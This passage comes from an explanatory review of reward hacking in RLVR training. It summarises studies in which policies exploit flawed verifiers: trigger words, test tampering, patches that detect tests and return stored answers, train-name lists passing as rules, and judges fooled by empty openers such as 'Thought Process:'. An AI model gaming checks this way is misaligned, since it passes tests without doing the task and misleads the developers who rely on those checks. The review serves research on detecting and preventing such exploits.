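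With few samples, accuracy depends on other parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same small-sample results can lead to very different limits as the number of samples grows, including perfect accuracy and, unless the curve is known to be concave, zero accuracy. In one of their tests, Qwen3-1.7B answered a question from GSM8K and several models scored its answers. Best-of-n accuracy was nearly identical for all the verifiers up to n = 3, then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier also gave equal accuracy with few samples and differed only with more.

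Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for a reward of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches the starting policy restricted to accepted responses as the penalty shrinks to zero. Rejection sampling at that threshold has the same limit. They suggest that the same ceiling may apply to trained models, but the theorem concerns the optimal policy, and GRPO may reach a different mixture of accepted responses that earns the same reward.

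### The earlier evidence from reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before RLVR became common. They studied reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Getting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human and defined the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against these.

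As optimization continued, the true reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed its prediction in an experiment with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true rewards. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

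Simple random error would not explain the decline. If the smaller model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing higher scores would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different form or that some other kind of error is involved.

A graded score can easily produce such a decline. Suppose the exploit in the first worked example scores 1.1 instead of 1, while right answers still score 1. Accuracy under the multiplicative update climbs to about 80% at step 12, then falls to 24% by step 50 and 1% by step 100. An exploit with even a slightly higher score eventually dominates, however rare it is at first. Dorner and colleagues prove a related result for best-of-n: when answers are either right or wrong, accuracy can fall with more samples only if answers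 in some range of higher scores are right less often than answers in a range of lower scores.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though they caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. Under the multiplicative update, the two are equivalent, because the optimal policy with a penalty of strength β has shares proportional to the starting share times e^(reward/β), and the update without a penalty reaches those same shares after 1/(βη) steps. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.1 corresponds to about 14 steps, and by then the FPR is above 90%.

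In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later extended the study of overoptimization to algorithms that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that seemingly harmless errors in verifiers that score unfinished responses can cause standard ways of generating text to fail badly.

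Evidence on how natural errors grow during RLVR is still limited. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with a real judge in which half the policies collapsed, most of them within about 170 steps. But they also cite Zhang's leaky programming tests, whose false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. They suspect that audits on fixed sets of responses understate how often a policy will produce exploitable false positives, but they found no study that measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

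## Which exploits a policy learns

A policy doesn't learn every exploit its verifier would reward. Egashira and colleagues planted dozens of trigger phrases, one per training run. Some runs ended with almost no right answers, while others did about as well as runs with an exact verifier. The initial false positive rate doesn't explain the difference, because it doesn't account for how the trigger relates to right answers, how easily the policy can produce it, how many prompts it works on, or how much reward the policy can earn without it.

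### Triggers that accompany right answers

Egashira and colleagues use a measure they call conditional advantage to describe how a trigger relates to correctness. They score the rollouts with the exact verifier, calculate each rollout's advantage as usual, and average over the rollouts that contain the trigger:

conditional advantage = sum of the true advantages of rollouts with the trigger ÷ number of those rollouts

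If two of four rollouts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A phrase that appears in both right rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, and a phrase that appears only in the two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −1. Advantages compare rollouts for the same prompt, so a phrase doesn't score well just because it is common on easy prompts.

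Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability s, and a share a of its responses with the trigger are right. In a large group,

conditional advantage = (a − s) ÷ √(s(1 − s))

OLMo3-7B's initial pass rate is about 16%. At that rate, a conditional advantage of +0.27 means that responses with the trigger are right about 26% of the time, and an advantage of −0.13 means they are right about 11% of the time.

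To find triggers, Egashira and colleagues sampled 16 OLMo responses to each of 640 sums and listed the three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the responses. After they removed phrases with symbols or numbers, 149 remained. Of these, 30 had a positive conditional advantage and 119 had a negative one. They trained a separate policy for each of the 30 and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. The table shows four of these runs.

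| Trigger phrase | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | The phrase at each addition step, with correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | The phrase at the first step, with correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | The prompt, over and over, with no answer |
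| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Correct answers without the phrase |

The other runs followed the same pattern. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at the start, because rewarding right answers also made the phrases more common. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but faded and did little harm if they were rare.

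"Reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the run with "reason step by" collapsed. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to frequency, and the growth calculation for rare exploits supports their explanation. Wrong responses containing the trigger made up about 11% of all responses for "reason step by" and 5% for "let me verify", so they probably outnumbered right answers on more of the harder sums for "reason step by". But the prompt also contains "reason step by step", so a policy can produce that trigger by copying the prompt instead of answering, while "let me verify" usually accompanies an attempt at the sum. Conditional advantage describes the responses that contain a trigger before training, and these may not resemble the responses that training eventually favors.

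The rarest phrases in this experiment appeared in about one response in twenty, or about 13 of the 256 rollouts in each step, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that appear once in a thousand responses. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases over single words partly because phrases showed a more consistent trend. Their rule for rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage also would not predict the complete collapses they saw when the initial FPR was very low.

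### Biases planted in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to follow detailed instructions or to answer health questions. One judge model scored each response against a list of criteria, and this score served as the true reward. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature. When two of the researchers graded a sample of responses, their scores differed from the first judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

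They planted four biases in each task, with one run per bias. The biases favored particular words, a warm closing, a three-part format, or the policy's praise of its own response. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus from the bias had clearly raised the average reward and the favored feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any onset, by dividing the odds that a good response has the feature by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses. If 20% of good responses and 30% of poor ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.58. The last column of the table uses a benchmark for the same kind of task to compare each policy with one trained without a planted bias.

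| Task | Bonus for | Odds ratio | Onset, step | Points lost on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| Instructions | Warm closing | – | Never | – |
| Health | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |
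| Health | Three-part format | – | Never | – |

Within each task, biases with higher odds ratios emerged earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the true reward reinforces a feature that accompanies good responses, so the policy tries it more often and discovers the bonus sooner. This matches Egashira and colleagues' explanation for why phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio in both tasks and did the most damage. Similarly, in Egashira and colleagues' study, phrases that accompanied wrong answers could cause a collapse, while the others caused only a plateau.

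The evidence for this ordering is weak. With three onsets per task, both tasks would show the predicted order by chance one time in 36. The odds ratios are also imprecise. When Wang and colleagues repeated the format run with different bonuses, the ratio varied between 0.86 and 0.95, so the small differences among the four higher ratios mean little. They repeated only two of the biases, each in a different task, yet they say that the relationship holds for every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias had a higher odds ratio than the bias toward particular words in health answers (0.88 against 0.79) but a later onset (step 316 against 133). The clearest result is that self-praise, with a ratio well below the others, appeared much later.

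Among triggers that accompany poor responses, Egashira and colleagues found that the rarer ones faded, whereas the policies in Wang and colleagues' study eventually learned self-praise. The difference may come from the rewards. A right answer to a decimal sum already gets the full reward, so adding "let me verify" gains nothing, but the bonus for self-praise raises the score of good and poor responses alike. The phrase runs were also planned for only 300 steps, and 18 of them stopped even earlier. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, but one exploit emerged after step 450, so a short run can miss an exploit.

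Wang and colleagues think the policy did not learn to exploit two of the biases because the relevant features were too rare in those tasks. For example, a response to a formatting instruction rarely has a warm closing. The researchers expect that longer training might have led the policy to exploit both, but they did not test this.

### Finding the trigger and producing it reliably

A policy can only learn a trigger it samples. Egashira and colleagues' main runs used 128,000 rollouts each. If a trigger's frequency stayed at one in a thousand, it would appear about 128 times in such a run, but at one in a million it would have only a 12% chance of appearing. The instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so it did not learn an exploit that ruined two base models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model reached a lower plateau with "Certainly" than the base models because the word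 was less closely tied to correctness in its responses. The model could already give many right answers without the word. Conditional advantage therefore depends on the policy as well as the trigger.

If the available responses include an exploit, a search can find it with very little feedback. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* ran a simple search over a fixed pool of prepared responses, some of which exploited flaws in the verifier. With a faulty mathematics checker, 94 of 100 searches found an exploit within two reward queries, and all 100 did so within four. The search didn't involve a language model, so the result doesn't show how often a policy would generate such responses.

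How often a policy uses an exploit before training is also a poor predictor of when the exploit will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which two small Qwen3 models solved programming problems under verifiers with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used a loophole. Some policies that used loopholes more often at the start reached onset later than policies that used them less. Onset for the same starting policy could also vary widely with the learning rate, prompt order and number of rollouts per prompt.

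Exploitation began earlier with larger groups. Suppose the policy never solves a certain problem but uses the loophole in 1% of its attempts. A group of 16 rollouts then has a 15% chance of including the exploit, compared with 47% for a group of 64. Under GRPO's formula, the average push toward the exploit is about 1.8 times as large in the bigger group. The onset also depends on chance, and even five full runs with the same settings gave an estimate of the median onset that was off by about 24%.

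After a policy has found a trigger, the reward it brings depends on how reliably the verifier responds to it. Let a be the policy's accuracy when it works normally, and f the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with the trigger. If the policy can add the trigger without changing its work, as with "Certainly", its expected reward rises from a to

a + (1 − a) × f

This is higher than a for any f above zero, so using the trigger word increases the average reward. But once every response contains the word, the verifier accepts wrong answers at random with probability f, and right answers still get more reward on average. Consistent with this, Egashira and colleagues found that lowering f made the plateaus less severe, both with "Certainly" and with the numerical tolerances.

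Answers that use the "python" trigger contain an invented result, so their expected reward is only about f. The exploit therefore increases expected reward only on sums where the policy's normal accuracy is below f. When f is 50%, a policy that is learning arithmetic soon exceeds that accuracy on many sums, which may explain why Egashira and colleagues' policies did not learn this exploit. When f is 80%, the exploit remains advantageous for much longer, which fits the temporary fall in Qwen's true reward.

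Some triggers are hard for the policy to produce on purpose, which may be why the FPR reached only about 50% even in the worst run with length-based errors. A policy can include a keyword by choosing a single token, but the length of a response depends on every choice up to the end. Wang and colleagues' format bias may have grown slowly for a similar reason. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the required format in 66% of trials and each of the other three features in at least 95%. During training on the instruction task, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and doubling the bonus to 1.0 did not speed this up. Particular words in health answers went from 20% to 60% in about 18 steps. This is only one format in one task, so the explanation is still a plausible guess.

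*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of an exploit more directly, though in evaluations rather than training. Five models played a word game in which a file containing the solution was hidden on the computer, at six levels of difficulty. The models cheated less as the file became harder to find and read. Two always cheated at the easiest level and never at the others. Training could make difficulty less of a protection, because a policy that cheats successfully even once at a harder level is rewarded for it.

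### Triggers that work on every prompt

An exploit that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as a keyword the verifier rewards, has an advantage that a calculation for a single prompt leaves out. Each time the keyword earns a reward, the update makes it more likely on every other prompt, whereas only the method behind a right answer carries over. The whole batch therefore pushes the parameters that produce the keyword in a consistent direction, while the updates from right answers go partly into details of individual prompts.

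Suppose, for illustration, that an update toward a right answer raises the probability of right answers on other prompts a tenth as much as on its own, while an update toward a keyword raises the keyword's probability equally on all prompts. With equal advantages, a keyword in 2% of rollouts would then gain as much on other prompts as right answers in 20%. Nobody has measured these proportions, and they must vary between tasks. Arithmetic skill carries over well between sums, as the trained policies' success on new sums confirms, but solving one unusual programming problem may help little with the next.

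The clearest natural examples come from judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which generic openings could fool the judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In the experiments where half the policies trained against a real judge collapsed, the collapsed policies mostly ended up giving empty responses. Both exploits work on any prompt and are very easy to produce. By contrast, the false positives in Zhang's leaky programming tests were wrong programs specific to particular problems, and they did not increase. This difference fits the argument about reach, but the studies also used different verifiers and tasks.

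Deng and colleagues included this spread between prompts in a simulator that predicts onsets. For every prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and any other response, and what happens on one prompt can change the probabilities on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of about 11%. This suggests that the simulator is at least partly right about how exploits grow, but it also models reinforcement within each prompt, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the spread between prompts contributes.

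The phrase "let me verify" worked on every prompt and still disappeared, so working on every prompt is not enough for an exploit to spread. It is also not necessary, since policies fully exploited the 10% tolerance even though it requires a different answer for every sum. They could do this because approximate answers were easy to produce. The main reason to treat reach as a separate factor is therefore the argument about shared parameters. A direct test would compare two triggers with the same initial frequency and conditional advantage, one that works on all prompts and one that works on only a few.

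### When right answers are scarce

An exploit's advantage also depends on how many other rollouts in its group solve the problem. In a group of 16, a single rollout that exploits the verifier has an advantage of +3.87 if all the others fail, +2.65 if one other is correct, and +0.88 if eight others are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on problems that the policy can't solve.

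*Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. According to the paper, this was probably because only the copies earned a reward. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which could solve more of the tasks. It still found an exploit, optimizing only the trivial operations and leaving the computationally demanding ones unchanged.

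Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the effect of scarce rewards. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems of medium and high difficulty, and gave both models the ability to interfere with the tests without telling them to do so. Both models tried this in many rollouts from the first step, but most attempts failed because their programs still could not pass the altered tests. Over roughly the next 15 steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, and after about step 25 they returned to tampering in a form that worked.

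This sequence occurred in all five random seeds for both models. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its attempts on new problems and Llama in 78.9%. When they could no longer tamper, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for models trained without access to the tests. Because the early attempts at tampering faded before the behavior returned, a developer might have wrongly concluded that the models had stopped for good.

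With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to it. Easier problems change more than the amount of honest reward, so Wu and Tang also kept the problems the same and limited how many correct rollouts could influence each update. They tried limits from 50 down to 10 of the 256 rollouts in each step, and both models returned to tampering sooner when the limit was lower. This is the most direct evidence for any of the factors that affect learning, because the experiment reduced the honest reward without changing the exploit.

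Deng and colleagues' results also suggest that the timing of honest rewards matters. Ordering the same problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse. When they used their simulator to choose better orders, the policies trained for almost twice as long before exploits became dominant. Grouping hard problems late in training may create the same kind of scarcity, though it could also affect the policy in other ways.

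### Exploits inherited from earlier training

Training before reinforcement learning can accidentally teach a policy exploits, which it may then sample when reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. For *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini to a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. o4-mini could also interfere with the check on its answer, and it occasionally did so when it couldn't find a solution. They kept every solution that passed the check, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were exploits.

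Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, both from the Qwen2.5 family, learned to exploit the check, and the other six improved at the puzzle. They then trained those six to imitate the o4-mini solutions before reinforcement learning. All six began with an exploit rate near zero, but in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, it rose to between 80% and 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B remained almost free of exploits, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. When they removed the exploits from the examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, its exploit rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. A small number of examples therefore led this model to learn the exploit but had little effect on some others.

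Models that resisted a few examples of an exploit could still learn it from more. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with all three shares, and got there sooner when the share was higher. In two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the rate levelled off at about 19% and 40% when 5% of the examples were exploits, and at roughly 45% to 52% with the larger shares. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle with exploits in 10% of the examples, and the policy again quickly learned to exploit the check when trained on the verifier reward alone.

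The examples also influenced which exploit the policy learned. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always disabled the check, which was one of the methods o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered an exploit through reinforcement alone, changed the puzzle so that an easy answer would fit. The examples may not be the only reason for this difference, since the two policies were also different models.

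Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, with some of the tests visible. Another model flagged solutions that appeared to be written only to satisfy those tests, and its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human judgments. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after imitation and rose to 17% only after reinforcement learning. The models couldn't use the puzzle's exploits on these problems, and instead wrote the expected outputs directly into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit verifiers as well as a specific trick.

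## What kinds of error real verifiers make

In most of the cases described so far, researchers either planted the exploit or gave the policy a way to interfere with its own tests. Accidental errors in ordinary verifiers are harder to classify. They are seldom random, since most verifiers repeat their mistakes, but repetition alone does not make an error exploitable.

### Answer checkers mostly reject

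Measuring how often a checker rejects right answers normally requires someone to decide which answers are right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 of them from existing datasets, in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a final period or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of these rewritten answers is a false negative. Changes that alter the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, test for false positives.

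Xin ran the rewritten answers through four checkers. Two of them are settings of the same open-source library, Math-Verify.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers off by one accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after clean-up | 95.2% | 0% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 16.0% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 0% |

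The second checker never rejected an equivalent answer it could read, but it returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. The rates don't cover exactly the same answers, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle.

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings. The library could accept an expression and reject the same expression followed by a period. Xin concludes that the main problem is simple text handling rather than difficult mathematics. However, the 93% partly reflects the mix of tests, because about half of the rewrites for this checker changed whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected those at almost the same rate as rewrites involving sets (37.2% and 37.5%).

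A policy won't produce all these forms equally often, so the rates in the table don't show how often a checker errs during training. Gupta and Joshi cite Cai and colleagues, who measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

Xin's other study, of errors within GRPO groups, suggests that the choice of checker can matter less on real rollouts. Xin scored about 200,000 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B with four rule-based methods. Exact text matching accepted 24.7%, and the most flexible method 26.3%. Switching between these two changed the sign of at least one rollout's advantage in only 0.83% of groups. Most answers were in a standard form that all four methods could read. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that all four methods share.

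The within-group correlation, 0.53 overall, also varied with the form of the answer, from 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace to 0.47 for fractions and 0.59 for other symbolic expressions. A policy should therefore learn to avoid whitespace errors more easily than the others, which tend to affect a whole group. In a partial test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall correlation was 0.66, so eight verdicts provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. These figures depend mostly on automatic judgments of which verdicts were wrong, because human reviewers labeled only 5,556 responses.

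The false positives in Xin's audit come from a numerical tolerance of one part in 10,000. The checker rejects every off-by-one answer when the right answer is below 10,000 and accepts every one when it is 10,000 or more, so it accepts 10,001 in place of 10,000. The overall false positive rate of 16% only reflects how many of the test answers were that large.

This error is systematic but may be hard to exploit, because the policy still has to come within 0.01% of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned model collapsed with larger tolerances but not with one this size. Xin did not train a policy against any of the checkers.

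### Unit tests mostly accept

Test suites usually err by accepting a program that fails on an untested input. Zhang measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhang trained policies on 250 Python problems from MBPP, using the original tests for one set of policies (about three per problem) and automatically generated tests instead for the other (about 105 per problem). Everything else was the same. The main policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five seeds and 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

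The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the longer ones. But on 292 new problems, scored with the longer tests, the policies trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind those trained on the longer tests. The upper confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Programs that failed the longer tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

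The longer tests can also be wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them and found that 47.6% were actually incorrect. The others included correct programs that the longer tests rejected and cases where a test used an invalid input. So incorrect programs were rewarded, but only about half as many as the raw count suggests.

The experiment also had limited room to detect harm, because both sets of policies improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems. A loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half of that gain.

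### Why the policies did not exploit the leak

The original tests did create an incentive to write wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the longer tests. Any GRPO update from those groups favored programs that passed the original tests but failed the longer ones.

False positives probably did not take over because no single mistake earned reward across many problems. A program that ignores negative numbers might pass on one problem and fail on the next. On the 77 problems where the verifier had accepted wrong programs in an initial check, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The mistakes also varied within problems. On the problem that was the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

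Zhang also sampled programs from the models before training. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent false positives, the programs that passed only the original tests gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often before training as after. Zhang concludes that the policies kept mistakes they already made and did not learn new exploits. This is why 16 pre-training samples per problem were enough to predict where the false positives would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

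Under the simple multiplicative update, false positives should remain a constant share of accepted programs, which is close to what Zhang found. The FPR can still rise. For example, if the tests accept every correct program and false positives stay at 15% of accepted programs, the FPR rises from 13% to 18% when the number of accepted programs rises from 50 to 60 per 100 rollouts.

Zhang also ran the two other models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth in the share. This result is less certain for Llama-3.2-1B than for the other model, because the test would have missed a rise of roughly four points about 63% of the time.

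All the policies had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too small to find a more general exploit, such as recognizing a test and returning its expected output. Zhang searched for signs of such behavior and found none.

### Coding environments built from real software

Larger models do write programs that recognize tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in a real software project by writing a patch (a set of changes to the code). Rajan asked a language model to write wrong patches that would pass each task's tests, then ran every patch that passed on the same inputs as the reference patch to confirm that the two behaved differently.

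On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8% on average over three runs. The same tests can therefore look much less reliable when a stronger model tries to exploit them.

These rates may also overstate what a policy would find by itself, because the attacker could read the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference is also not necessarily wrong. With the reference visible, only 21.8% of the tasks had a Sonnet 5.5 patch that differed from it on an input described in the issue.

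Rajan then examined patches that tests had already rewarded. SWE-smith, a public training set, includes 5,016 records of an agent's work that were kept because the final patches passed, and were used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and found that 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input described in the issue. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, and reviews by other models gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the share judged wrong was 5.4%. No human checked these judgments.

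Some of the wrong fixes were incomplete, such as one that loaded only 400 of 589 components. Others targeted the tests. One patch skipped the exact path that the test checked, and another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

The coding model learned from these records by imitation, not reinforcement, but Khalifa and colleagues found that imitation data with only 1.2% exploits can prepare some models to exploit a verifier later. Wrong fixes made up more than 1.2% of each of Rajan's two training sets, though many may teach only ordinary mistakes rather than exploits. Rajan makes no claim about their effect on training.

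Tests of this kind also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an audit in which OpenAI found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Adding tests can make it worse. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the reference patch.

### Checks of a proxy property

Some verifiers work as written but check something easier than the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and states which trains travel east. The model has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The usual verifier checks only that the rule labels every train correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it doesn't explain the difference.

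Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming all the trains and cars and applying the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because its names no longer exist. The table shows results for the 250 hardest puzzles.

| Model | Solved with a rule | Passed with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% |
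| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

Some of the lists looked like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, then named the cars individually.

Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR because they found none from models trained without it. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 produced no lists even though it was trained with RLVR. Comparing the two larger OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 was trained with the same set-up but more reinforcement learning. OLMo-3.1 passed 13 of 1,000 puzzles with a list, and OLMo-3 passed none that way.

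Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model twice, once with the usual verifier supplying the reward and once with a stricter one. In the first run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The usual verifier's score then kept rising while the stricter verifier's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

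Listing names works on every puzzle and takes almost no reasoning, whereas each rule has to be discovered separately. On hard puzzles, the policy also rarely earns reward by finding the rule. Both conditions favored exploits in the earlier experiments with planted errors, and both were weaker in Zhang's MBPP tests.

The stricter check can also produce false positives. An answer that identifies each eastbound train by a full description of its cars, instead of by name, would still pass after the renaming, even though it expresses no general rule.

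### Judges mostly accept

Cai and colleagues found that a language model used as the verifier gave 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on the MATH-500 data for which the rule-based checker gave no false positives. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

The best-known failure of a judge appeared in the run that reduced a policy's outputs to "Thought Process:". *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy then answered 94.26% of 5,000 new questions with that opener alone and nearly all the rest with similar ones, such as a promise to solve the problem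 step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. The run's KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contained only punctuation or a generic opener. The table shows each judge's FPRs on these responses across five datasets, alongside its accuracy on VerifyBench, which contains more ordinary responses.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average FPR on empty responses | Highest FPR |
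|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The judges' accuracies are within about 3 points of each other, but their average false positive rates range from 6% to 81%. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary responses would learn almost nothing about this weakness, because an untrained policy rarely gives such empty answers.

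Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of the policy's. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's instructions. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions. The explanation may therefore hold for arithmetic but be incomplete for other tasks.

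They also fine-tuned smaller judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers. The 7-billion-parameter version had an average FPR of 0.1% on the ten responses, none of which had appeared in its training data. Its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5%. They did not train a new policy against it, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would find another trigger.

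After 5 of 10 policies collapsed in *AdvJudge-Zero*, mostly into empty outputs, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) tested a hardened judge during training. As Gupta and Joshi report, the researchers had fine-tuned the judge on short strings that had fooled it. The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented collapse in all eight cases where it had occurred across two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the original errors.

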